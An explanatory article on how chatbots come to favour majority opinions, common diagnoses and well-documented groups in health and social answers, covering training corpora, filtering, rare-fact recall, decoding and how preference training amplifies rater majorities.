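# Majority Bias from Training Data in Chatbot Answers to Health and Social Questions

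## What does it mean for a chatbot to favour the majority?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, produce their text with a large language model (from here on, a model). A model learns from an enormous quantity of writing, most of it from the internet, in which some opinions, illnesses and kinds of people appear far more often than others. A chatbot shows majority skew when its answers favour the most common opinion, case or group more than the question justifies.

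A person with a runny nose in January probably does have a cold, so a chatbot that names a cold first has made no mistake. Favouring the majority becomes a problem when details in the question point to a different answer and the chatbot still gives the common one, or when the question has no correct majority answer, such as whether to have a third child.

### How companies build a chatbot

A chatbot's model first learns from a body of text called the training corpus. Developers collect web pages, books, forum posts, news articles, scientific papers and computer code, then remove duplicates, spam and other unwanted material. The remaining text can run to trillions of words. Developers do not design the corpus to reflect how common each opinion or disease is in the population.

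The first stage of learning is pretraining. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The software then adjusts the model's billions of internal settings so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this process across the whole corpus.

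Suppose that 950 of 1,000 passages about a headache and a stiff neck mention muscle tension, and five mention meningitis. A model trained on them will put most of its probability on muscle tension. The model does not count passages, and it can generalise from related text, but frequency still strongly affects its answers. It can easily reproduce a fact that the corpus repeats thousands of times, but it may never produce one that appears twice. Researchers use the term "long tail" for the many facts, diseases and views that each appear rarely in the training corpus. There are so many of them that a large share of people will eventually ask about one.

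After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce five more, as if completing a list. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers. In the next stage, preference training, human raters or another model standing in for them compare several answers to the same question, and the model being trained is adjusted towards the answers they prefer. Much of a chatbot's politeness, caution and tone comes from this stage. The raters' own tastes also have some influence, and the mathematics of the adjustment can turn a modest preference into a near-unanimous one. Recent models also practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, many of them in mathematics and programming, but answers to questions about how to live cannot be checked this way.

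When a user types in a question, the model writes its reply one token at a time, using the probabilities it has learned. The company can give it extra material then. With web search switched on, the system looks up pages and gives the model their text along with the question. Health records can be added in the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* announced in January 2026 that users could connect medical records and wellness apps, and *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that OpenAI was extending the feature to users across the United States.

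Giving a chatbot a user's health record or search results can change a single answer, but it doesn't change the model's training. It could reduce majority skew, since a record of kidney disease gives the model a reason to depart from the standard advice on painkillers. If the record lacks the relevant detail, the model relies on its training data. Search may also add its own skew, because popular pages tend to rank first.

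### Four meanings of majority skew

People use "majority bias" to mean four different errors, and evidence that chatbots make one is not evidence that they make the others. The example questions and answers below are invented.

One error is to repeat the most common opinion. Suppose a woman asks whether she should give up her job to care for her father, who has dementia. The chatbot replies that her own career and wellbeing come first and that she should look into professional care. Many people would agree, but many others, including most of the people she knows, might believe that a daughter's duty comes first. The reply does not mention this disagreement.

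A chatbot can also favour the majority by assuming the most common illness. For example, a man asks why his eyelids droop and he sees double by the evening, and the chatbot answers that his eyes are tired and he should spend less time at a screen. Tired eyes are very common, but drooping lids and double vision that get worse through the day are also classic signs of myasthenia gravis, a rare disease in which muscles weaken with use.

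A chatbot can also describe the best-documented group as if it were everyone. Suppose a user asks what the early rash of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, looks like, and the chatbot answers "a red ring that slowly spreads." That describes the rash on pale skin fairly well, but on dark brown skin the redness can be hard to see and the rash may look more like a bruise. This is an omission, meaning the answer leaves out something the user needed. Omissions are hard for users to catch because nothing in the answer is false.

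Finally, a chatbot can give the average outcome as if it were certain. Suppose a patient asks when she will walk normally after a knee replacement, and the chatbot answers that she will in three months. Even if three months is typical, many patients need longer and some go on having pain, so the answer is wrong to say "will". Researchers study this as a problem of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

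### Facts, values and base rates

How much weight a majority view deserves depends on whether a test can settle the question. A doctor can test for the condition of the man with drooping eyelids, but no test can settle the woman's question about her ailing father.

The majority is often right on questions of fact. Most medical writing about colds correctly says that antibiotics do not cure them, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The number of texts that agree is a useful clue, since many of the writers relied on people who had checked, but evidence outside the texts settles the question. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium caused most of them. A model trained on the medical literature of 1980 would have given the majority view and been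 wrong.

On a question of values, a majority view does not establish the right answer. If 80 people in 100 would put a parent with dementia into a care home, a woman asking whether to do so learns something about those people, and perhaps about what her neighbours will think, but not what she should do.

Many health questions involve both facts and personal values. A man deciding whether to have a blood test for prostate cancer needs to know how many deaths screening prevents and how many men are treated because of it for cancers that would never have harmed them. These facts are the same for all men of similar age and risk. But he also has to decide whether a small cut in his chance of dying from the disease is worth the risk of incontinence to him. A chatbot that only tells him what most men choose hasn't answered that question.

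Giving weight to what is common is most justified in diagnosis. A sensible diagnosis starts from the base rate, which is how likely a person is to have a condition before anything is known about them in particular, and adjusts as details come in. The base rate is often taken from the condition's prevalence, the share of a population that has it at a given time.

An invented example shows how much details can change which condition is most likely. In a population of a million, 50,000 people have a common condition and 200 have a rare disease. Double vision affects 1% of the first group, or 500 people, and 80% of the second, or 160 people. If nobody else has double vision, a person who reports it has a 76% chance of having the common condition. A chatbot is right to name that condition first, though the rare disease, at 24%, surely deserves a mention. The person then adds that their eyelids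 droop. If this is true of 5% of the 500 and 60% of the 160, it leaves 25 people with the common condition and 96 with the rare disease. The rare disease is now more likely, at 79%, so a chatbot that still names the common condition first is showing majority skew.

A rare disease is one whose prevalence falls below a legal or scientific threshold. The European Union sets this threshold at 1 person in 2,000, and United States law sets it at 200,000 people nationwide, or roughly 1 in 1,700. These thresholds are based on the number of patients, but a model learns from text, where a rare disease can appear often and a common one seldom.

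### Who asks chatbots about health

OpenAI announced in January that over 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. By July its figure had passed 300 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Both figures are OpenAI's counts of its own traffic, and they give little information about who these people are.

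*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a report for the polling organisation Pew Research Center, found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. In March, the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) reported that 32% had turned to AI for health advice in the past year. A second KFF (2026) poll, published in June, found that 29% did so at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. Two surveys from October 2025 found somewhat lower figures: Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* and a poll by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, described in *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025).

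| Survey | When | Adults | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burke-Garcia (NORC) | October 2025 | 1,096 | Has ever used AI for health information | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | October 2025 | 5,111 | Gets health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| KFF, first poll | February–March 2026 | 1,343 | Used AI for health advice in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, second poll | May 2026 | 2,480 | Uses AI for health information at least monthly | 29% |
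| Kikuchi and colleagues (Pew) | June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever uses chatbots for one or more of eight health purposes | 34% |

The questions differ too much for the last column to show a trend. KFF's monthly figure is a better guide to growth. NORC's follow-up, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, also reports growth, with the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and over and among first-time users.

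People use AI for health questions mainly because it is quick. In KFF's first poll, 65% of those who had used it this way said wanting quick advice was a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private. The cost of seeing a provider was a reason for 19%, and 18% had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. That last figure was 38% among users under 30 and 6% among users aged 50 and over.

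Many of the questions are about diagnosis, where a habit of assuming the most common illness would do the most damage. In Pew's June survey, a quarter of all adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, which is half of the 1,919 respondents who use chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). Another 15% of adults use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

Ethnic minorities use chatbots for health more than White Americans on most of these measures. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% of White adults, 35% of Black adults, 39% of Hispanic adults and 56% of Asian adults did so, though the Asian figure covers English speakers only. Pew's October survey had the same overall pattern, and KFF's second poll also found more use among Hispanic than White adults. The exception is KFF's first poll, which found no difference by ethnicity for physical health. In the same poll,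 however, 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had asked AI for mental health advice, compared with 12% of White adults.

For people without health insurance, the answer is a more cautious yes. They were modestly more likely to get health information from chatbots in Pew's October survey, even after the researchers accounted for age, income and other factors. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports frequent use by 11% of uninsured and 7% of insured people. KFF's first poll again found a gap only for mental health, where it was wide (30% against 14%). *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*, a summary from the Texan policy group Texas 2036, puts the combined share for physical and mental health at 40% of uninsured adults and 32% of all adults. A sample of 1,343 contains few uninsured people, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

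In Pew's June survey, adults with higher incomes and more education were more likely to use chatbots for health, which suggests that disadvantaged people in general do not rely on them most. Chatbots were used for health by 48% of upper-income adults and 28% of lower-income adults, and by 44% of college graduates and 23% of people with no more than a high-school education. Use also varied by age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over. These breakdowns do not show how many users have a rare disease.

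Some users have few safeguards against a bad answer. In KFF's first poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but only 42% of those who had asked about their mental health saw a professional. NORC found that people without a regular source of care also trust AI health information slightly more. In Pew's June survey, 95% of health users called the information at least somewhat helpful. This is weak evidence against majority skew, because a patient who has never heard of myasthenia gravis has no way to notice that the chatbot left it out.

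## Does the training text match the real population?

Training text does not match the real population, and nobody designed it to. Some people write a great deal online and others write nothing, developers delete part of what they collect, and the medical literature has gaps. It is less clear how much this mismatch affects chatbots' answers to health questions. The founding study on this question found that models are bad at ranking groups by how much disease they have, but that their rankings also do not closely follow the training text.

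### What goes into a training corpus

Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages and gives the archive away, supplies the raw material for many corpora, including Google's C4 (2019) and Hugging Face's FineWeb (2024). Developers then add other collections. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 60% of the training text for OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 came from Common Crawl, 22% from a second set of web pages, 16% from books and 3% from Wikipedia.

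Reference works make up a small part of the training text. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), an audit of six public corpora, lists about 156 billion tokens for C4, a collection of web pages, and 4.3 billion for Wikipedia. Dodge and colleagues found that the largest single source in C4 was Google's patent website, which includes machine translations of foreign patents, so some of C4's English was not written by people.

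Companies now reveal little about their training text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on models and found that some, including those for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, did not mention how the developers filtered out harmful text. Nearly everything researchers know about training text therefore comes from public corpora, which may differ from those used to train today's chatbots.

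### Who is missing

English made up 89.7% of the training text for Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, and other human languages made up about 2%, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025). The rest was mostly computer code. For Llama 3, the share of other languages rose to about 8%. English makes up a much smaller share of the web, though estimates vary widely. W3Techs (2026), which surveys websites, finds English on 49.7% of those whose language it can identify. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, counts pages instead of sites and puts English at about 20%, barely ahead of Chinese at 19%.

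English-speaking countries are not equally represented either. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% of the pages in C4 were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 American pages there were about 340 from India, 10 from the Philippines, six from Pakistan and three from Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Counting pages by server location exaggerates the gap, because a clinic in Lagos may rent a server in Virginia. But the datasets that researchers publish for building and testing language systems also cover countries unevenly. *AtlasNLP* (2026), which catalogues these datasets, found that five countries account for 36.4% of the explicit links between datasets and countries, and that 39 of 197 countries have none. Including links that the researchers inferred lowers the 39 to 29.

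The right answer to a health question can depend on where the user is. A fever in Lagos may well be malaria, while a fever in Chicago almost never is. A model trained mostly on American pages has far more examples like the Chicago case, and a user in Lagos may not think to mention the city.

Many people write nothing online because they don't use the internet. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technology, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026 and 2 billion do not (ITU (2026)). Internet use is lower in low-income countries (32%, compared with 93% in high-income ones), in the countryside (63%, compared with 82% in towns), and among people outside the 15 to 24 age group (74%, compared with 86% within it), according to a Chinese news report on the same figures, *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (Wang (2026)).

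These figures count users, many of whom read without posting. They also don't measure who gets written about. Doctors publish a lot about dementia, but people with advanced dementia publish very little, so a corpus can contain plenty of text about their illness and almost none about what living with it is like.

### What the filters remove

Developers filter the raw text in several ways. They use blocklists to delete any page that contains a forbidden word. They may also use a toxicity classifier, which is trained to recognise abusive language, or a quality classifier, which scores how closely a page resembles text they already trust, such as Wikipedia.

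C4's developers filtered its text with a blocklist that included words such as "sex" and "porn" and was originally drawn up to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the list and found that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, about 31% belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual, while other groups dealt with science, medicine and health.

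The dialect percentages are less certain than they look, because a program trained on tweets assigned the dialects. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same program on 12 public corpora and had three native speakers of African American Language check some of the C4 documents it picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 45% of the documents the program was least sure about and 23% of those it was most sure about. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Some of the text C4's blocklist removed was probably of this kind.

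Even with these false matches included, Deas and colleagues found that African American Language made up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in most of the corpora, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that keeps only educational pages. Of the 16 filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with White Americans.

Some filters remove more text about women than about men, and others remove more about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over samples of Common Crawl and counted the mentions of named people each removed. The blocklists and toxicity classifiers removed a larger share of mentions of women. The largest gap came from the blocklist used for C4, which removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. The quality classifiers removed far more text, between 11% and 45% of mentions,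 and a larger share of mentions of men. They were also poor at removing harmful text. One deleted 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those that the other filters had marked as harmful.

The newest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), also covers transgender people. Its sample included only sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 blocklist had flagged 77% of the sampled sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. Because the sample left out unflagged sentences, these percentages compare the groups but do not show how much text about either one filtering removes from a corpus.

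Two human annotators then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. That figure is probably high, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. One of the sentences a toxicity classifier had flagged explained how someone examining a wart scrapes off a little skin to look for tiny blood clots. One annotator wanted to keep it because people with warts would otherwise lose health information.

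These studies show what filters delete, but not how much the deletions change a chatbot's answers, because none of them compared a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text.

### Gaps in medical research

Even a corpus that included every medical paper would have the same gaps as the research. Trials of new drugs have often left out pregnant women, frail older people and people with several illnesses, partly to protect them and partly because their results are harder to interpret. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration advised drug companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early trials, and it reversed this advice in 1993. That year, Congress required research funded by the National Institutes of Health to include women and minority groups. Black and Hispanic Americans still make up a smaller share of participants in many US drug trials than of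 the population.

Even basic statistics on who has which disease are patchy. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) tried to find how common 89 diseases are in each of the main ethnic groups in the United States. About two-thirds of the way through the list, it was clear that the sources did not match. Some covered one institution and others the whole country, the years ranged from 2010 to 2023, and many gave no breakdown by ethnicity. The researchers ended up with comparable official national figures for 15 diseases. They could not find a consistent set of figures for the other 74, so a model could not have learned one from the published record.

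### Counting diseases and groups

Chen and colleagues collected these figures to find out whether the groups that a corpus mentions alongside a disease are the groups that have it, and whether models repeat the corpus's pattern. They chose The Pile, a public corpus of 825 gigabytes of English text, because some openly available models were trained only on it. They searched it for the 89 diseases and for words that refer to six ethnic groups and three genders, then counted how often a disease and a group appeared within 250 tokens (about a long paragraph) of each other.

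White was the most mentioned ethnic group for 87 of the 89 diseases, usually followed by Black. Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders came last. The real figures look very different. Among the 15 diseases with usable data, Indigenous people had the highest rate for 10, including diabetes, asthma and coronary artery disease, and White people had the highest rate only for heart attacks. (For chronic kidney disease the table gives Indigenous people a rate of zero, which almost certainly means that the figure was missing.)

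But this comparison overstates the corpus's error, because one figure is a count and the other is a rate. A corpus that mentioned every patient equally often would still rank White Americans first for most diseases because they are the largest group, and Indigenous Americans last because there are so few of them, however high their risk.

The table shows the difference for diabetes. The rates and mentions come from Chen and colleagues, and the population shares come from *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier count by some of the same researchers. Multiplying each group's rate by its population share gives a rough split of American cases. The last two columns show each group's share of the total for these five groups.

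| Group | Share of US population | People with diabetes per 10,000 | Rough share of cases | Share of mentions near diabetes in The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58% | 860 | 50% | 48% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 1,320 | 25% | 9% |
| Black | 12% | 1,310 | 16% | 27% |
| Asian | 6% | 1,140 | 7% | 11% |
| Indigenous | 0.7% | 2,350 | 2% | 5% |

White people's share of the mentions is close to their share of the cases. Hispanic people are the clearly underrepresented group, with a quarter of the cases but 9% of the mentions. Indigenous people have the fewest mentions, but still more than their number of cases would predict, perhaps because The Pile also covers Indigenous peoples outside the United States. The pattern for high blood pressure is much the same.

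But an Indigenous woman who asks about her own risk needs the rate, and hers is the highest in the table. If a model ranked each group's risk by how often the group is mentioned, it would rank hers the lowest.

### Do models know who gets ill?

To compare two rankings, Chen and colleagues used a measure called Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of groups and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. Tau is the number of pairs in agreement minus the number in disagreement, divided by the total number of pairs:

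τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and unrelated rankings have a tau near 0.

For diabetes, the order by mentions in The Pile is White, Black, Asian, Hispanic, Indigenous, while the order by real rate is Indigenous, Hispanic, Black, Asian, White. The two orders agree on only one of the ten pairs of groups, since both put Black people above Asian people. Tau is therefore (1 − 9) / 10, or −0.8. A corpus that mentioned the groups exactly in proportion to their cases would also score badly, at −0.4, because the number of cases depends on a group's size as well as its rate.

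To get a ranking from each model, the researchers then wrote ten template sentences, one of which said that patients with a certain disease are usually from a certain group in America, and filled in every combination of disease and group. A model gives each sentence a score that reflects how likely the model is to produce that sentence. For each disease, the researchers averaged each group's scores over the ten templates, ranked the groups by their averages, and compared this ranking with the ranking by real rates. This comparison is fairer than the one with raw counts, though "usually" could still refer to the largest group rather than the one at highest risk.

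The models' rankings matched the real rates poorly. For Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on The Pile, tau against the real rates was close to zero at every size. The researchers also tested models in wide use at the time, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen1.5, in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. None had a correlation with real prevalence above 0.35, and the median was −0.05. Neither further training on medical text nor preference training corrected the rankings.

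### Why copying does not explain the result

There is only weak evidence that the models copied the corpus's mistakes. Pythia and Mamba were trained on The Pile, which the researchers could search in full, and the ethnic group these models ranked first often differed from the one The Pile mentioned most. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost all 89 diseases, while Indigenous people were second from last in The Pile for 86 of them. On gender, larger models followed the corpus less closely than smaller ones. The match was no better for diseases that The Pile mentions often.

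The training corpus, The Pile, probably had some influence. Pythia's and Mamba's rankings were mostly closer to those in The Pile than to the real rates, especially for gender, and Pacific Islanders ranked last in both the models' output and the corpus. But a simple count of mentions would have predicted the models' output poorly.

The test itself may be part of the explanation. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 ranked Asian people first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases, although Asian people had the lowest real rate for 11 of them. It produced only three different orders in total, which suggests that the scores depended mostly on the name of the group and hardly at all on the disease.

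The language of the question also affected which racial group the models favoured, even though disease rates in America are the same whatever language someone asks in. The Qwen1.5 models tended to favour Asian people in English and Chinese, and Black people in Spanish and French. Llama 2 and Mistral favoured Black people in English and Spanish, and White people in Chinese and French. Chen and colleagues had no good explanation, though they suspected that the mixture of languages in pretraining had more influence than later training.

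The word counts are also inaccurate because the search counted "white" as a mention of White people even when it referred to white blood cells. The researchers tried software that could tell these uses apart, but it was too slow for a corpus of this size. They had to leave out models such as GPT-4 because the companies that run them do not generally release the scores the test requires.

The models tested are now several generations old. Scores for template sentences are also only indirect evidence of what a chatbot would tell a patient. Newer tests provide better evidence because they compare complete answers about patients of different backgrounds.

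### Mentioned often, but not the majority

Hansen and colleagues counted mentions in another corpus and found that a different group was mentioned most often. They searched RedPajama, a public imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama model, for 18 diseases and looked for words about race or ethnicity in the surrounding 100 words.

| Group | Share of race-linked disease mentions | Share of US population |
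|---|---|---|
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Pacific Islander | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Black people are mentioned most often here, while White people are mentioned most often in The Pile, even though Chen and colleagues based their method on the one used in this earlier study. The order evidently depends on the corpus and the list of search words. For example, The Pile contains many biomedical papers, so mentions of white blood cells may have raised its count for "white". "Black" is also ambiguous because it can describe a colour. In both studies, Black people were overrepresented relative to their share of the population, and Hispanic people were underrepresented.

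Hansen and colleagues suggest that Black people are mentioned so often partly because of a "white default", in which writers tend to state a patient's race only when the patient is not White. If one case report describes "a 54-year-old Black man with chest pain" and the next describes "a 54-year-old man with chest pain", many readers will assume that the second man is White. Only about 8% of the disease mentions in RedPajama had a word for race or ethnicity nearby, so a search for such words cannot identify which group the other 92% refer to.

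The same researchers compared their counts with patient descriptions that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. Black patients with high blood pressure were slightly over-represented in the corpus and greatly over-represented in GPT-4's descriptions. Hispanic patients with tuberculosis were under-represented in the corpus but over-represented in GPT-4's descriptions. The researchers suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small amount of text, or form it indirectly, such as by linking an ethnic group with poverty and poverty with illness.

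A group can be the majority in a corpus without being mentioned often. White patients can be the assumed case in text that seldom describes them as White, and a model trained on that text may give advice that suits them without using the word. Black patients can be a minority and still be mentioned repeatedly alongside certain diseases. For them, the more likely error is a stereotype, in which the model links the group to a disease more strongly than the facts justify.

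## How does training turn a lean in the data into a one-sided answer?

Models do not reproduce opinions in the proportions of their training corpus. An opinion found in 60% of the relevant passages may turn up in more or less than 60% of a model's answers, and *Cross-Care* showed that a count of mentions predicts model output poorly. Several steps lie between the corpus and the reply, and most of them favour what was already common.

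### Why rare facts are hard to learn

In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues reported that a model's accuracy on a factual question rose strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned the question's subject. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) lists several later studies that also found lower accuracy on obscure subjects than on well-known ones.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of this research, explains why the drop occurs. Each passage in the corpus changes the model's internal settings slightly, so a fact that appears in 10,000 passages pushes them in roughly the same direction 10,000 times. When a fact appears in only two passages, later changes from unrelated text can undo its effect. Rare names also tend to break into more tokens than common words, which makes them harder to learn.

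Pretraining also rewards likely guesses, whether or not they are true. In an example from the survey, a model completes a sentence about someone born in eighteenth-century France with "peasant". Most people there were peasants at the time, so the guess usually scores well, but it doesn't use any information in the corpus about this particular person.

Smith and colleagues measured how much frequency matters. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change (about 1.2 million published works) to preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works). Software then checked whether each reference existed and had the right details, and a model judged its relevance. For 16 models of known size, this formula gave the best fit to the scores, which run from 0 to 1:

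score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the model's number of parameters (its internal settings) in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. P and S together explained 60% of the variation in scores. According to the formula, making a model ten times larger improves its recall as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic.

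Increasing model size has not closed the gap, however. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many, to score 0.90 on both. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the sizes of the models used to fit the curve.

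When the smallest models could not recall a reference, they filled the gap with something common. Eight of the nine political science references from one of them were the same famous book with different publication years. Another gave "Smith" as an author's surname in all 24 topics. A chatbot that answers "tired eyes" to a question about myasthenia gravis may be making a similar substitution, although the study tested only references. It also did not vary how often a topic appeared in training, so it cannot prove that frequency caused the differences. (One of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the checking software. The others tested its accuracy without using his ratings.)

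### Facts that a model has stored but cannot find

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that when the best models fail on a rare fact, they have usually stored it but fail to retrieve it. Researchers used to assume that a model that failed this way had never learned the fact.

Researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and checked whether it could fill in the missing piece. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked ordinary questions without the passage. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to directly recall a quarter to a third of them.

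Popularity had a much larger effect on recall than on storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Among the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Thinking, in which a model writes out intermediate working before it answers, raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 percentage points and of popular facts by 11, roughly halving the gap.

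Models also find it harder to recall a fact when the question reverses the order in which the text presented it. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the text's order and 74% when it reversed that order. This could affect diagnosis, because a medical article usually names a disease and then lists its symptoms, whereas a patient starts with the symptoms. However, Calderon and colleagues did not test diagnosis, and thinking reduced GPT-5's gap from nine points to two.

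Wikipedia facts are also fairly easy cases, because someone thought each one was worth an encyclopedia entry. A model may not store a side effect at all if only two case reports mention it.

Even a model that retrieves a rare fact may retrieve only part of it. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about obscure topics, each with more than one verified answer. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer to more than 97% of the questions. But the best openly available model gave all the verified answers for only 52% of questions, and openly available models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did so for about 5% on average. A user who gets one of three correct answers has no obvious reason to ask for the others.

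### Choosing the likeliest answer

The simplest way to turn a model's probabilities into words is greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%. If 100 people ask the question, all 100 get the first answer, with no sign that the second had a 40% probability.

For a question of fact, always giving the more likely answer is the best policy. If the 60% is an accurate estimate of the chance that the first answer is right, giving it every time will be right 60% of the time. Giving each answer in proportion to its probability will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). For a question of values, there is no such gain in accuracy to make up for never giving the other answer.

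Most chatbots pick tokens partly at random, favoring likely ones, rather than using pure greedy decoding. Developers can adjust the randomness. One setting, the temperature T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31. Other settings remove unlikely tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If that total is 90% and one token has 92%, no other token can appear. Badhe and colleagues point out that the correct token for a rare fact is often among those removed.

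Random variation between answers does not fully solve the problem, because most people ask a question only once. Someone who gets the 40% answer learns no more about the disagreement than someone who gets the 60% answer. A longer reply can describe both positions, and preference training strongly influences whether it does.

### How preference training enlarges a majority

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives from the standard method what preference training should do when raters disagree about which of two answers is better.

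Suppose that a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. Developers first convert the raters' choices into a score for each answer, called a reward and written r(A) or r(B). The usual conversion, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the share preferring A depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Solving for the difference gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

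If 80% of raters prefer A, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. If they are evenly split, it is zero.

Training then raises the probability of answers with high rewards, but applies a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the model could start producing strange text that happens to score well. The penalty is a number β (beta) multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The smaller β is, the further the raters' preferences can move the model from its starting point.

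Let x₀ be the probability of A before preference training and x its probability afterwards, with B taking the remainder in each case. Training looks for the x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

x·r(A) + (1 − x)·r(B) − β [x ln(x / x₀) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x) / (1 − x₀))]

The first two terms are the average reward and the rest is the penalty. At the maximum, a tiny change in x makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to x is zero:

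r(A) − r(B) = β [ln(x / (1 − x)) − ln(x₀ / (1 − x₀))]

Replacing the left side with ln(p / (1 − p)), dividing by β and removing the logarithms gives the result:

x / (1 − x) = x₀ / (1 − x₀) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

The trained odds of A over B equal the raters' odds, raised to the power 1/β, times the starting odds. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100.

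The table shows how often the trained model would choose A if it started with A and B equally likely.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | practically 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

The model matches the raters' split only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and a 55/45 split becomes about 88/12.

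The starting odds carry over from pretraining, so a lean in the corpus and a lean among the raters multiply. If the model already favoured A by 60 to 40, the same 55/45 split among raters would raise A's chance to 92%. The two leans can also conflict. If the model initially gave A only a 10% chance, the 55/45 split would raise this to 45%, leaving B slightly ahead. A stronger majority outweighs the starting odds. With 80% of raters behind it, A would end up ahead by more than 100,000 to one.

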